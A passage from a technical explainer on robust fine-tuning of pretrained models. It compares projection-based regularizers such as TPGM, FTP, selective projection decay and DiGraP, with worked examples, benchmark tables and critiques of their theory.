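Here m is the number of training examples, d the number of values in an input, c the number of classes, C the largest absolute input value and ρ the fastest rate at which the loss can change with the network's output. For layer j, Bⱼ limits the MARS norm of the weights and Dⱼ limits their MARS distance from θ0. Pretraining largely determines the Bⱼ, but fine-tuning can control the Dⱼ, and halving every Dⱼ halves the middle term. A similar bound for Euclidean distance gets worse as the resolution of a convolutional network's feature maps increases, but the MARS bound doesn't, because a convolution reuses the same weights at every position and each weight appears at most once in any row of the matrix that represents the convolution.

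The bound is of no practical use as a guarantee. Its product contains a factor of 2 for every layer, and in a 101-layer network these factors multiply to about 10³⁰, while the loss being bounded never exceeds 1. Gouk and colleagues evaluated the bound on a small network trained on handwritten digits and found it orders of magnitude tighter than two alternatives, but still too loose to guarantee performance or choose between models. It also covers only test data from the training distribution, so it gives no reason to expect better OOD accuracy.

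The experiments are stronger evidence for projection than the bound is. The table shows accuracy after fine-tuning an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-101, averaged over five runs. The last column gives each method's average rank among seven methods across seven datasets, where 1 is best.

| Method | FGVC-Aircraft (%) | Oxford Flowers (%) | Caltech 256 (%) | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 51.8 | 76.7 | 75.3 | 6.71 |
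| L2 penalty (L2-SP) | 60.2 | 83.1 | 79.9 | 4.00 |
| L2 projection | 69.6 | 86.9 | 78.5 | 2.57 |
| MARS penalty | 58.5 | 75.9 | 79.2 | 5.57 |
| MARS projection | 72.0 | 87.4 | 79.1 | 1.86 |

With either norm, the projection did better than the penalty on all seven datasets except Caltech 256. The advantage nearly disappeared when Gouk and colleagues repeated an earlier experimental set-up on Stanford Dogs, birds and food. There, the MARS projection and L2-SP scored within 0.4 points of each other. They suspect the cause is overlap with ImageNet, which also affected the 2018 Dogs result. That set-up also added random crops and flips to the training images, which may have reduced the benefit of either regularizer.

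### Setting a different limit for each layer by hand

A single radius suits pretrained layers poorly because they move different distances during fine-tuning. Li and Zhang (2021), in *Improved Regularization and Robustness for Fine-tuning in Neural Networks*, fine-tuned a ResNet-18 on seven datasets and measured each layer's distance from θ0 relative to the size of its pretrained weights. The upper layers, nearest the output, moved much further than the lower ones. When they imposed one shared limit, it affected only the top layers because the lower layers never reached it.

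One approach lets the limit grow with depth. Layer i may move at most D·sⁱ⁻¹, where D is the limit for the first layer and s is a scale factor above 1. If s = 2, the fifth layer may move 16 times as far as the first. This needs only two numbers, D and s, but it assumes that the right limits rise exponentially from input to output.

Searching for a separate limit for each layer is infeasible. The ViT-Base transformer has 154 groups of trainable parameters if weight matrices and bias vectors count separately. Even two candidate limits per group would give more than 10⁴⁵ combinations.

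### How TPGM learns the radii

The Trainable Projected Gradient Method (TPGM) avoids this search by treating the radii as parameters and learning them by gradient descent. Tian, Dai and colleagues (2023), in *Trainable Projected Gradient Method for Robust Fine-tuning*, start from a problem with two levels. The inner level finds the weights that minimise the training loss within given radii, and the outer level finds the radii whose resulting weights have the lowest loss on separate validation data. Solving the inner problem afresh for every choice of radii would take far too long, so TPGM alternates between the two:

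1. The optimizer takes an ordinary, unlimited step on a batch of training data, which gives θ̃.
2. TPGM freezes θ̃, projects it with the current radii and computes the projected network's loss on a batch of validation data. It then adjusts the radii, and nothing else, to lower this loss.
3. TPGM projects θ̃ with the new radii, one for each layer.

The gradient in the second step has a simple form. When a layer lies outside its radius, increasing γ slides the projected weights outward along the layer's displacement. If g is the gradient of the validation loss at the projected weights, the derivative with respect to γ is

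∂J/∂γ = g · (θ̃ − θ0)/‖θ̃ − θ0‖₂.

In the two-weight example, the displacement has direction (0.6, 0.8) and the projected weights are (1.3, 2.4). Suppose the validation gradient there is (−1, 0.5). The derivative of the validation loss with respect to the radius γ is then −0.6 + 0.4 = −0.2, so a slightly larger radius would lower the loss. A plain gradient step of size 0.1 raises the radius from 0.50 to 0.52. If the derivative were positive, the step would shrink the radius. If a layer is already inside its radius, a small change in γ doesn't change its weights, so the derivative is zero. TPGM starts every radius near zero, so a layer can move far from its pretrained weights only if the validation gradients increase its radius.

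This procedure is greedy. The projection removes any update that does not lower the validation loss at once, even one that might have helped many steps later. Tian and colleagues saw some underfitting for this reason when they fine-tuned a ResNet-50 pretrained with MoCo-v3, a method that learns from unlabelled images. They fixed it by adding a term that makes the projection pull neighbouring layers in the same block back by similar amounts. This raised ID accuracy by one point and lowered average OOD accuracy by 0.4.

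TPGM works with either the MARS or the L2 norm. Tian and colleagues tried both and reported the better one in each setting, which was MARS for ResNets and L2 for the vision transformer. Users therefore still have to choose the norm, even though the radii need no manual tuning.

### Tight lower layers and looser upper layers

In a CLIP ResNet-50 fine-tuned on DomainNet photographs, TPGM kept the early blocks close to θ0 and allowed most of the change in the final pooling layer. When Tian and colleagues cut the training set to a tenth of its size, the learned radii became much smaller throughout the network. In a CLIP ViT-B fine-tuned on ImageNet, the early transformer blocks again had the tightest limits.

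The usual explanation is that lower layers detect general features, such as edges and textures, which are useful for almost any image task, while upper layers are more specialised. But Li and Zhang found that upper layers also move further without limits, so larger distances there are not enough to show that TPGM's limits reflect where change is harmful. The comparison with unrestricted training is more informative. On CLIP ViT-B, TPGM reduced the distances of the lower blocks by more than those of the upper blocks. Raw L2 distances also grow with the number of weights in a layer, so comparing layers of different sizes can mislead.

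More recent work on robots partly supports a similar ordering. Huang and colleagues froze different parts of models that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. On SimplerEnv, a simulated benchmark, freezing all or part of the vision encoder raised the success rate on familiar tasks by 7 to 17 points, while freezing the language layers reduced it almost to zero. The effects were less consistent elsewhere. For example, freezing the early language layers helped on one benchmark and hurt on another. MAPS returns to a schedule set in advance, which constrains the early vision layers tightly and loosens steadily toward the language layers.

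### Projection after training as a layer-by-layer WiSE-FT

For CLIP ViT-B, Tian and colleagues did not project during training at all. They fine-tuned the model in the ordinary way to reach weights θ1, then learned the radii in 200 steps on validation data and projected once. For layer l, the result is

θₗ = θ0ₗ + rₗ(θ1ₗ − θ0ₗ), where rₗ = min(1, γₗ/‖θ1ₗ − θ0ₗ‖₂).

This is WiSE-FT with a separate, learned mixing ratio rₗ for each layer, about 150 in all. (The main text of the paper specifies the L2 projection for this experiment. An appendix lists MARS instead, which would give every row of a matrix its own ratio.)

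Like WiSE-FT, this version works only if accuracy stays high for the weights between θ0 and θ1. Averaging the pretrained and fine-tuned weights of CLIP's ResNet-50 drastically lowers accuracy. For the ResNets, Tian and colleagues therefore projected after every training step, so that the remaining weights could adapt to the limits during training. The ViT-B results come from a different procedure and are evidence about mixing ratios, not about limits imposed during training.

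### What TPGM's theorem shows

Tian and colleagues support TPGM with a theorem about linear regression. Targets follow y = θ*·x exactly, with no noise, and there are fewer training examples than weights, so many different weight vectors fit the training data perfectly. Let θ be any one of them and let r be the projection ratio, so that the projected weights are θ0 + r(θ − θ0). The average absolute error on new inputs is then at most

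(1 − r)ετ + (ε + r‖θ − θ0‖)τ⊥,

where ε = ‖θ0 − θ*‖ is the distance from the pretrained weights to the true ones. The span of the training inputs is the set of directions that can be built by adding and scaling them. For a new input, τ is the average length of the part inside this span and τ⊥ the average length of the part outside it.

A smaller r pulls the weights closer to their pretrained values. This raises the first term, because the model fits the training directions less well, and lowers the second, because the weights move less in directions where the model has no data. Tian and colleagues conclude that a layer with good pretrained weights, and therefore a small ε, should have a tight limit. They expect ε to be smaller in lower layers, which would explain why the learned limits are tighter there.

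The theorem is correct as a bound, but it gives little support to this reading. The bound is linear in r, with slope ‖θ − θ0‖τ⊥ − ετ, so it is minimised at r = 1 (no pulling back) if the slope is negative and at r = 0 (a full return to θ0) if it is positive. Minimising the bound therefore never favours the intermediate limits that TPGM learns.

The solution that gradient descent finds also differs from the arbitrary θ in the theorem. As in the feature-distortion analysis, weights that start at θ0 change only within the span, where they reach the correct values. Pulling them back toward θ0 undoes these correct changes and leaves the errors outside the span as they were.

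Suppose the pretrained weights are θ0 = (0, 0), the true weights are θ* = (1, 1), and the only training input is (1, 0), with target 1. Gradient descent from θ0 reaches (1, 0), and projection with ratio r changes this to (r, 0). The squared distance from the true weights is then (1 − r)² + 1, which equals the average squared error on new inputs if their two coordinates are uncorrelated and each has an average square of 1. This squared distance falls steadily from 2 at r = 0 to its minimum of 1 at r = 1, so projecting with any r below 1 increases the error.

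Even in this case, minimising the bound can lead to a bad choice. If new inputs have an average length of 1 along the first coordinate and 2 along the second, the bound's slope is 2 − √2. Because this slope is positive, the bound is smallest at θ0, which is the worst choice available when the coordinates are uncorrelated.

Projection helps in this model when training has drifted outside the span. The weights (1, −0.2) also fit the training example perfectly, but the second weight has moved away from the truth for no reason. After projection the weights are (r, −0.2r), and their squared distance from (1, 1) is

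(1 − r)² + (1 + 0.2r)².

This is smallest, at 1.38, when r = 1.6/2.08, or about 0.77. Without projection, it is 1.44. The gain is small because one ratio scales both weights, so reducing the harmful movement also reduces the useful movement. In linear models, both Adam's separate scaling of each weight and ordinary weight decay can cause such drift.

The feature-distortion example gives a better argument for limiting the layers during training. Fine-tuning in that example ended with an encoder coefficient of 1.60 on x₁ and a head of 1.25, although the correct head was 2. If a radius of 0.3 stops the encoder coefficient at 1.3, the head has to grow to about 1.54 for their product to reach 2. The answer along x₂ then improves from 1.25x₂ to 1.54x₂. TPGM's theorem does not cover this benefit because its model has no separate head, and so no distortion to prevent.

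### What the validation data can measure

The validation data come from the same distribution as the training data, and Tian and colleagues state that they used no OOD data in training. The procedure does not measure accuracy under distribution shift, so any gain in OOD accuracy is a by-product of choosing radii that work well on held-out ID data.

In the regression example, suppose that every ID input lies along (1, 0). Validation loss then depends only on the first weight's error, so it is lowest at r = 1 and cannot detect the drift in the second weight. In the feature-distortion example, every encoder radius eventually allows a perfect fit to ID data, so validation loss cannot identify the radius that works best along x₂. Starting the radii near zero may help, since a layer then moves no further than fitting the ID data requires.

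Validation data do help when ID inputs vary in directions that a small training set missed. The theorem covers this case, in which new inputs come from the training distribution but extend outside the span of the few training examples. It describes overfitting to too little data, which is consistent with TPGM's tighter radii when Tian and colleagues reduced the training set. The theorem does not cover a change from photographs to sketches, because the sketches come from a different distribution.

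In the CLIP ViT-B experiment too, radii learned from ID validation loss alone left the weights too far from θ0 for the best OOD accuracy. With these radii, TPGM kept nearly all of the fine-tuned model's ID accuracy but had lower average OOD accuracy than WiSE-FT at a ratio of 0.5. To exceed WiSE-FT's OOD accuracy, Tian and colleagues added a penalty that shrank the radii further, and chose its strength to bring ID accuracy down to about WiSE-FT's level.

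### How FTP reuses the training gradients

TPGM's second step takes a lot of computation because it runs the network forward and backward on another batch. Tian and colleagues listed this nested training loop as the method's main limitation in their conference slides. Tian, Liu and colleagues (2023) removed the loop in *Fast Trainable Projection for Robust Fine-Tuning*. Their method, FTP, calculates the gradient for the radii from the gradient that training already computes.

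At step t, ordinary training computes the gradient gₜ of the loss at the current weights θₜ₋₁, using a new batch of training data. Those weights are themselves the result of the previous projection, so they depend on the previous radius. The chain rule gives

∂J/∂γ = gₜ · (θ̃ₜ₋₁ − θ0)/‖θ̃ₜ₋₁ − θ0‖,

which has the same form as TPGM's gradient but needs no further pass through the network. FTP uses the MARS norm, so in practice it computes this product for each row of the matrix and adds up the results. A projection changes the length of a row's displacement but not its direction, so the current weights and θ0 contain everything that the formula needs.

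FTP then uses gₜ both to take the optimizer's ordinary step to θ̃ₜ and to update the radius with Adam. It projects θ̃ₜ with the new radius. This radius suits the previous weights, so an exact method would project those again. FTP assumes that the radii change slowly enough for a one-step delay not to matter. Tian and colleagues justify this assumption by pointing to Adam's momentum, which averages each radius gradient with earlier ones.

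FTP uses the new training batch in place of TPGM's validation data. FTP computed the update without this batch, so the batch can still reveal a step that helped only on the previous one. But after the first epoch the network has already trained on every image, so the batch is not held out in the usual sense. FTP's radii are therefore a weaker safeguard than TPGM's against memorising the training set, and they contain no more information about OOD accuracy.

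FTP can also underfit, so it multiplies every positive radius gradient by a factor κ between 0 and 1. Positive gradients shrink the radii, so a smaller κ weakens the regularization, and at κ = 0 the radii can never shrink. Tian and colleagues used the default, κ = 1, for image classification and semantic segmentation, but chose κ = 0 for labelling human body parts and estimating surface orientation.

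FTP's radii followed much the same pattern as TPGM's. In a ResNet-50 with 174 separate limits, the radii grew from almost zero and then levelled off, and they were generally smallest in the early layers.

### What the methods cost

Tian and colleagues report that FTP brings an average speedup of 35% over TPGM. The table gives their times in seconds per training step.

| Model and task | Plain fine-tuning | L2-SP | MARS projection | TPGM | FTP |
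|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo-v3 ResNet-50, DomainNet | 0.35 | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| CLIP ResNet-50, DomainNet | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 1.07 | 0.68 |
| Swin-Tiny, PASCAL segmentation | 0.29 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.61 | 0.40 |

FTP takes 34 to 36% less time per step than TPGM, and 17 to 46% more than plain fine-tuning. TPGM roughly doubles the time per step when it updates the radii at every step, but total training time can increase much less. On one ResNet run, it rose from about 29 hours to 34. When TPGM projects only once, after training, it adds negligible time.

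Projection methods are commonly criticized for the computation they require. *LARGO* (2025), which introduces a method for training a small number of added weights, calls computation a major drawback of TPGM for large models. *Directional Gradient Projection for Robust Fine-Tuning of Foundation Models* (Huang, Tian and colleagues, 2025) makes the same criticism of both TPGM and FTP, and adds that their limits are often too strict and cause underfitting. Its alternative has no radius. When the task gradient would push a layer further from θ0, the method removes part of the component that points directly away from θ0 and leaves the sideways movement unchanged. Junjiao Tian and Zsolt Kira, two of the paper's five authors, also worked on TPGM and FTP, so this criticism comes partly from those methods' own developers.

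### From weight changes to feature changes

The FTP paper also offers a reason why limiting weights should protect features. Tian and colleagues consider the difference between the two models' features, Δh(x) = h(x) − h₀(x), where h₀ is the pretrained model and h the fine-tuned one. Suppose that this difference changes slowly with the input, so that for any two inputs x and x′

‖Δh(x) − Δh(x′)‖ ≤ L‖x − x′‖.

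The constant L is called a Lipschitz constant. If the pretrained features have a Lipschitz constant of L₀, then by the triangle inequality, the fine-tuned features have a Lipschitz constant of at most L + L₀. So when L is small, the fine-tuned model is hardly more sensitive to input changes than the pretrained model.

For a single linear layer, the projection controls L directly. The biases cancel, which leaves Δh(x) − Δh(x′) = (W − W₀)(x − x′). If we measure a vector by its largest absolute entry, the smallest valid L is the MARS norm of W − W₀. In the earlier example, the rows changed by (0.3, −0.1) and (0.1, 0.1), so L is 0.4. Changing each input by at most 0.1 can therefore change the difference between the two models' features by at most 0.04. Projection to a radius of 0.2 halves this bound to 0.02.

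The result is exact for one layer. To cover a whole network, Tian and colleagues multiply the layers' constants, and they acknowledge that the resulting bound is not tight. The bound also limits how much features change in response to a change in the input, but a shift such as photographs to sketches changes the input a great deal.

### Growing and shrinking radii

The developers later questioned how much of this learning TPGM and FTP need. In a September talk, *Out-of-Distribution Robustness when Finetuning Foundation Models*, Kira (2024) observed that a growing radius often has no effect, because the weights stay within it and no projection takes place. On this account, regularization happens mainly when a radius shrinks.

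FTP's runs with κ = 0 do not fully fit this account. Their radii could not shrink, yet FTP still did better than plain fine-tuning on both tasks, with clean and corrupted images. This is probably because radii that start near zero limit how fast each layer can leave θ0. The surface-orientation results are consistent with this explanation, since giving the lower layers smaller learning rates produced almost the same errors as FTP.

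Kira concluded that a method need not store radii or determine when to increase them, as long as it can detect when to pull a layer back toward its pretrained weights. Tian and colleagues built selective projection decay on that idea.

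## How does selective projection decay choose which layers to pull back?

L2-SP pulls every layer toward θ0 at every step, and Tian and colleagues regard this uniformity as its main weakness. A penalty strong enough to keep the model near θ0 also stops useful layers from learning, while a weaker one hardly restrains the model. In their tests on DomainNet clipart, the strongest L2-SP setting cut ID accuracy from about 80% to 27%. Selective projection decay (SPD) instead tests each layer at every step and pulls only the layers that meet the test toward θ0.

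### One step of SPD

SPD adds a few lines to Adam. At each training step, it treats every layer as follows:

1. Compute the gradient g of the task loss at the layer's current weights θ, and take Adam's ordinary step to θ̃.
2. Compute the inner product g · (θ − θ0) of the gradient and the layer's displacement from its pretrained weights. If the result is zero or negative, keep θ̃.
3. If the result is positive, replace θ̃ with θ̃ − λr(θ̃ − θ0).

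The user sets one strength λ for the whole network. The factor r, called the deviation ratio, compares the layer's distance from θ0 before Adam's step (d) with its distance after the step (d̃):

r = max(0, d̃ − d) / d̃.

The gradient points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. A positive inner product therefore means that, to first order, the loss would fall if the layer moved a little way straight back toward θ0. (Tian and colleagues write the test with the opposite sign.)

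If Adam's step has increased the distance and the layer meets the test, the layer ends up at a distance of

d̃ − λ(d̃ − d).

Suppose a layer has two weights, displaced from θ0 by (0.3, 0.4), so its distance from θ0 is d = 0.50. If the gradient is (1, −0.5), its inner product with the displacement is 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1, which is positive, so the layer meets the test. Suppose Adam's step then changes the displacement to (0.20, 0.48), which increases the distance to 0.52. With λ = 1, SPD removes the whole increase and returns the distance to 0.50. With λ = 0.5, it removes half the increase, leaving a distance of 0.51. With λ = 2, it removes twice the increase, leaving a distance of 0.48.

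Even at λ = 1, the layer doesn't return to its earlier weights. Its displacement is now about (0.19, 0.46), which has the same length as before but a different direction, because SPD restricts only the length.

The test is also applied once to the whole layer, not to each weight. In the example, the first weight contributes 0.3 to the inner product and the second contributes −0.2, so the loss would fall if the second weight moved further from its pretrained value. SPD still pulls the second weight back, because it shrinks the movement of every weight in the layer by the same factor.

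### Deriving the test from the penalty strength

The test comes from hyper-optimization, a technique that trains an optimizer's settings by gradient descent along with the weights. Tian and colleagues start from the L2-SP step

θₜ = θ̃ₜ − ηα(θ̃ₜ − θ0)

and treat the penalty strength α as trainable. With θ̃ₜ held fixed, the chain rule gives

∂J/∂α = −η gₜ₊₁ · (θ̃ₜ − θ0),

where gₜ₊₁ is the gradient of the task loss at θₜ. If the inner product is positive, the derivative is negative, so a slightly stronger penalty would have lowered the loss and gradient descent would increase α. SPD does not train α. It uses only the sign of the derivative, as a switch that turns the pull on or off.

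SPD's criterion for choosing layers is closely related to the radius gradient in FTP, as Kira pointed out in his talk. SPD responds to the same signal that makes FTP shrink a layer's radius.

The gradient gₜ₊₁ shows whether a stronger penalty would have helped at step t, but training computes it only after step t is over. SPD therefore applies the result to the next step. At step t, the test is gₜ · (θₜ₋₁ − θ0) > 0. The only weights this requires are the current ones and θ0. The exact form of L2-SP, which bases the pull on the weights before Adam's step, would have required weights from two steps earlier.

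The lag can matter when steps are large. In the two-weight example, the inner product was 0.1 with the old displacement, but with the new displacement of (0.20, 0.48), the same gradient gives 0.20 − 0.24 = −0.04. By that measure, pulling the new weights back would slightly raise the loss. In practice, steps are usually tiny compared with the total displacement, except near the start of training, when the displacement is only a few steps long.

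Kira's slides give a version of the test that adds up the inner products from all the steps so far and pulls a layer back only while the total is positive. If earlier steps add up to −0.3, a single value of 0.1 leaves the total at −0.2 and the layer isn't pulled back, whereas the published algorithm would pull it back immediately. The running total is closer to the original idea of training α, since gradient descent would also accumulate evidence over many steps. It should react less to a single unusual batch, but it would be slower to pull back a layer that had started moving in a harmful direction.

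### Deriving the deviation ratio from projection

When a layer's distance d̃ from its pretrained weights exceeds a radius γ after a step, projection removes a fraction 1 − γ/d̃ of its displacement. If γ equals d, the layer's distance before the step, this fraction becomes the deviation ratio, (d̃ − d)/d̃. SPD with λ = 1 therefore projects a selected layer back to its previous distance. Values of λ below 1 let that distance grow more slowly, and values above 1 can make it shrink.

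The ratio makes λ much easier to choose than an L2-SP coefficient. In the example, λ = 1 removes about 3.8% of the displacement. A separate L2-SP step would need a coefficient of about 1,900 to remove the same share at 2 × 10⁻⁵, the learning rate Tian and colleagues used for DomainNet. They recommend starting at λ = 1, and used 1 for the main DomainNet comparison, 1.4 for ImageNet and 2.2 for segmentation. They chose the ImageNet and segmentation values by accuracy on ID validation data, so λ, like TPGM's radii, doesn't directly reflect distribution shift.

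### What the test selects

Tian and colleagues interpret the test as a measure of consistency. If a layer's latest gradient supports the direction in which the layer has been moving, continuing should lower the loss further. If the gradient opposes that direction, continuing may raise the loss, yet momentum can keep the layer moving the same way. This helps a model trained from scratch escape poor solutions, but it can take a fine-tuned model unnecessarily far from a good starting point, so SPD slows the layers whose gradients oppose their movement.

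There is a complication. Under plain gradient descent, a step changes the squared distance from θ0 by

−2η g · (θ − θ0) + η²‖g‖².

When a layer meets the test, the first term is negative. For a small learning rate η, it is also much larger in magnitude than the second, so the layer is already moving back toward θ0. The deviation ratio is then zero, and SPD does nothing for any λ. In the two-weight example, plain gradient descent with η = 0.1 changes the displacement from (0.3, 0.4) to (0.20, 0.45), which reduces the distance to θ0 from 0.50 to 0.49.

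SPD therefore acts only when the actual step differs enough from a small step down the current gradient. This can happen because Adam scales each weight separately. In the example, Adam moved the second weight 1.6 times as far as plain gradient descent did, which was enough to increase the distance. Momentum can also cause it. With Adam's usual settings, the latest gradient makes up only about a tenth of the running average, so a layer can keep moving outward for several steps after its gradient has reversed. Even a plain gradient descent step can overshoot if it is too large. With η = 0.2, gradient descent changes the displacement to (0.1, 0.5), at a distance of 0.51.

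In the feature-distortion example, when training takes small steps, the gradient always pushes the encoder's coefficient on x₁ higher, so the encoder never meets SPD's test. Unlike a well-chosen penalty or radius, SPD therefore leaves the head at about 1.25 instead of the correct 2.

### Noisy gradients

The consistency explanation needs an established direction of movement, and Tian and colleagues acknowledge that a layer has none at the start of training. For this stage, they offer an explanation based on noise. Each gradient comes from a random batch, so it differs from the average gradient over the whole dataset. After one step of plain gradient descent, the displacement is proportional to −g₁, and a layer meets the test at the next step if g₁ · g₂ is negative. This product can be written as

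g₁ · g₂ = ‖(g₁ + g₂)/2‖² − ‖(g₁ − g₂)/2‖².

The first term reflects what the two batches have in common and the second how much they disagree, so the product is negative when the disagreement is larger. Standard theory for stochastic gradient descent gives a weaker guarantee of improvement when gradient noise is large relative to the average gradient, so SPD would restrain the layers that have less to gain from their next step.

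The algebra is correct but only loosely supports this conclusion. Two batches give a poor estimate of the noise in a layer with millions of weights. For independent batches, the expected value of g₁ · g₂ is the squared length of the average gradient, which is never negative, so any single negative result is partly chance. Adam also complicates the argument. Its first step depends almost entirely on the sign of each gradient entry, so the test at the second step compares g₂ with the signs of g₁ rather than with g₁ itself.

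Noise probably remains important later in training, because momentum lets a layer continue outward even when the latest batch favours a return. A simple calculation gives a sense of the effect. Suppose that every step would lengthen a layer's distance by the same amount, and that the layer meets the test on a share p of its steps. SPD then multiplies the average growth by

1 − λp.

With λ = 1, a layer that meets the test on 30% of its steps moves outward at 70% of the speed it would have without SPD. At λ = 2.2, the value used for segmentation, a layer that meets the test on more than about 45% of its steps moves back toward its pretrained weights on average. Under these assumptions, SPD slows layers with inconsistent gradients more. It can slow a layer whose average movement is useful if gradients from individual batches conflict often enough.

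### Preserving knowledge or correcting the optimizer?

Tian and colleagues present SPD as a way to fit new data while retaining pretrained knowledge, but its update doesn't measure that knowledge. The pretrained weights serve only as a reference point, and the gradient comes entirely from the new task. A layer can therefore overwrite a valuable pretrained feature without being selected if it steadily lowers the new task's loss.

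SPD seems better understood as a correction of the optimizer than as direct protection of pretrained knowledge. This is an inference from the update rule, and no experiment by Tian and colleagues isolates it. A clean test would repeat their comparison using plain gradient descent with a small learning rate, where SPD should make almost no difference if the inference is right.

Correcting the optimizer may still preserve many pretrained features. When Tian and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on DomainNet photographs, the weights ended 0.51 from their pretrained values with SPD, compared with 1.53 with AdamW, and in-distribution accuracy improved. Much of the movement under AdamW was evidently unnecessary for the task, and such movement can damage features for no benefit. Which features survive is then a by-product of moving the weights less.

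Kira's toy example illustrates how such a correction can also affect where training ends. He ran Adam with SPD on Himmelblau's function, a standard two-variable test function with four equally good minima. SPD discouraged movement across the landscape, and training reached a minimum close to the starting point. A deep network also has many solutions that fit the training data about equally well, but a two-variable example can't show whether the nearest one in weight space keeps the most useful features.

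### Limitations that the developers state

Tian and colleagues designed SPD for fine-tuning. The method assumes that the pretrained weights θ0 are already good and that small changes in a few layers are enough to reach a good solution. They expect SPD to do badly in pretraining, where it would hinder layers that need to change a lot.

They also expect the benefit to depend on what the pretrained model has seen. Staying close to θ0 can't preserve an ability that the model never had. None of their models fine-tuned on another DomainNet domain reached 16% accuracy on quick doodles, with or without SPD. They think this is because CLIP's pretraining data contained few such drawings.

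Like L2-SP, SPD needs a stored copy of θ0, except with LoRA.

### DiGraP and the opposite test

Directional Gradient Projection (DiGraP) also uses the inner product of the gradient and the displacement, but it acts when the product is negative. Huang and colleagues treat fine-tuning as minimising two objectives, the task loss J(θ) and ½‖θ − θ0‖². Their gradients are g and θ − θ0. If the inner product of these gradients is negative, the objectives conflict, because a small gradient descent step on the task loss also moves the layer further from θ0.

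DiGraP resolves the conflict by changing the task gradient to

g − ω [g · (θ − θ0) / ‖θ − θ0‖²] (θ − θ0).

The approach adapts PCGrad, a 2020 method for training one network on several tasks whose gradients conflict. The projection strength ω ranges from 0, which leaves the gradient unchanged, to 1, which makes the new gradient perpendicular to the displacement.

Suppose the displacement is again (0.3, 0.4) but the gradient is now (−1, 0.5). The inner product is −0.1, so SPD does not pull the layer back, but DiGraP changes the gradient. At ω = 1, the new gradient is (−0.88, 0.66), whose inner product with the displacement is zero. Adding an L2-SP penalty with a coefficient of 0.4 would produce the same gradient. In this sense, DiGraP is L2-SP with a coefficient that varies between layers and steps and is zero when there is no conflict.

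The table compares the methods' responses to a layer's current gradient.

| Method | Loss falls if the layer moves further from θ0 | Loss falls if the layer moves back toward θ0 |
|---|---|---|
| L2-SP | Pulls the layer back | Pulls the layer back |
| SPD | Does nothing | Pulls the layer back if Adam's step increased its distance |
| DiGraP | Removes part of the outward push | Does nothing |

SPD and DiGraP also act at different points in the update. SPD changes the weights after Adam's step, so it can undo the effects of momentum and adaptive scaling, and it mostly restricts the movement they add. DiGraP restricts the task gradient before it enters Adam's averages, so even at ω = 1, Adam can turn a perpendicular gradient into a step with an outward component.

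Anyone implementing DiGraP should follow the paper's explanation and diagram rather than its pseudocode, which reverses the two cases. The paper's formula for the equivalent L2-SP coefficient also contains an error. It divides by ‖g‖², but the derivation requires ‖θ − θ0‖². In the example, the formula would give 0.08 instead of 0.4.

### How DiGraP learns its projection strength

Full projection from the beginning could prevent a layer from fitting the new task, since it would block any gradient that points directly away from θ0. DiGraP therefore gives each layer its own ω, starts it at zero and trains it. The user sets only the learning rate for ω. If pₜ₋₁ is the part of the previous gradient that lay along the displacement, the derivative of the loss with respect to ω is

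η gₜ · pₜ₋₁.

ω falls when two successive gradients both move the weights toward θ0 or both move them away, and rises when one moves them toward θ0 and the other away. DiGraP's learned strength therefore also measures consistency, even though the method uses the opposite test. Huang and colleagues found that the average ω rose from zero during training and then levelled off.

In the feature-distortion example, fixing ω at 0.5 makes the encoder move half as fast relative to the head, and both its coefficient on x₁ and the head end at about 1.41. This is better than a head of 1.25 but still short of 2. If DiGraP instead learns ω by the rule above, every gradient step moves the encoder outward, so the strength stays at zero and the head ends at 1.25 again. Like TPGM's radii, the learned strength cannot correct for an error that does not show up in the ID data.

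Huang and colleagues found a small advantage for learning the strength ω instead of fixing it when they fine-tuned PaliGemma, a model that answers questions about images, on DomainNet photographs. Average OOD accuracy was 61.2% with a learned strength and between 60.1% and 60.8% with three fixed ones. But changing the learning rate for ω moved the learned version's accuracy between 60.0% and 61.2%, so the advantage is smaller than the effect of tuning that learning rate.

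In a vision-language model, DiGraP's equivalent penalty was weaker in the early vision layers than in the later ones, whereas TPGM usually held early layers closest to θ0. These patterns need not conflict, because DiGraP's penalty is large only when the task gradient pushes a layer away from θ0. The weak penalty in the early layers may just mean that the gradient barely pushed them away.

Huang and colleagues acknowledge that DiGraP's light regularization is a disadvantage on test data very different from the training set. Stronger regularization might reduce accuracy on the fine-tuning distribution and under mild shifts. They also have not established how DiGraP performs when the pretrained model is not robust.

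### Later selective methods

SPD selects layers at each step but uses the same λ for all of them. MAPS, the 2025 method for robot-control models, keeps SPD's test and deviation ratio and gives every layer its own strength:

λₖ = λmax [1 − (k − 1)/(n − 1)],

where k is the layer's position in an order that runs from the image encoders to the language layers, and n is the number of layers. With five layers and λmax = 2, the strengths would be 2, 1.5, 1, 0.5 and 0. New parts without pretrained weights, such as the component that outputs robot movements, also get a strength of zero.

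Huang and colleagues made this change after SPD with a single λ left all the main parts of a robot-control model at similar distances from their pretrained weights. On unfamiliar SimplerEnv tasks, that version raised the success rate from 8.9% to 13.6%. Freezing DINOv2, one of the model's two image encoders, raised it to 33.6%, and MAPS raised it to 35.8%. SPD's test alone did not show that the image encoder needed much stronger protection than the language layers. This fits the view that the test detects inconsistent movement, not the value of what a layer already contains. However, the gain from MAPS was 26.9 points for this model but only 1.5 for another, MiniVLA-VQ.

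A method can also select individual weights to decay. *Cautious Weight Decay* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) applies ordinary decay toward zero only to weights that the optimizer is already moving toward zero or leaving unchanged. In the two-weight example, a similar rule centred on θ0 would have pulled back the first weight and let the second continue outward, whereas SPD had to scale both.

Selective pulls can avoid a drawback of L2-SP, which shifts the solution away from the minimum of the task loss. Chen and colleagues proved that, in the limit of very small steps, several common optimizers with their selective decay still approach points where the gradient of the original loss is zero. With plain gradient descent, the decay can only speed up the fall in the loss, because it acts only where shrinking a weight also lowers the loss to first order. The proof does not cover SPD, but SPD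 has a similar property at a task minimum, where the exact gradient is zero and no layer meets its test. Gradients from random batches are not zero there, however, so SPD can still pull layers back.

*Robustness Preserving Fine-tuning using Neuron Importance* also avoids penalizing all parameters equally, by applying a weight-distance penalty selectively according to an importance measure. The method depends on that measure reflecting the abilities worth keeping.

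## How well do these methods preserve out-of-distribution accuracy?

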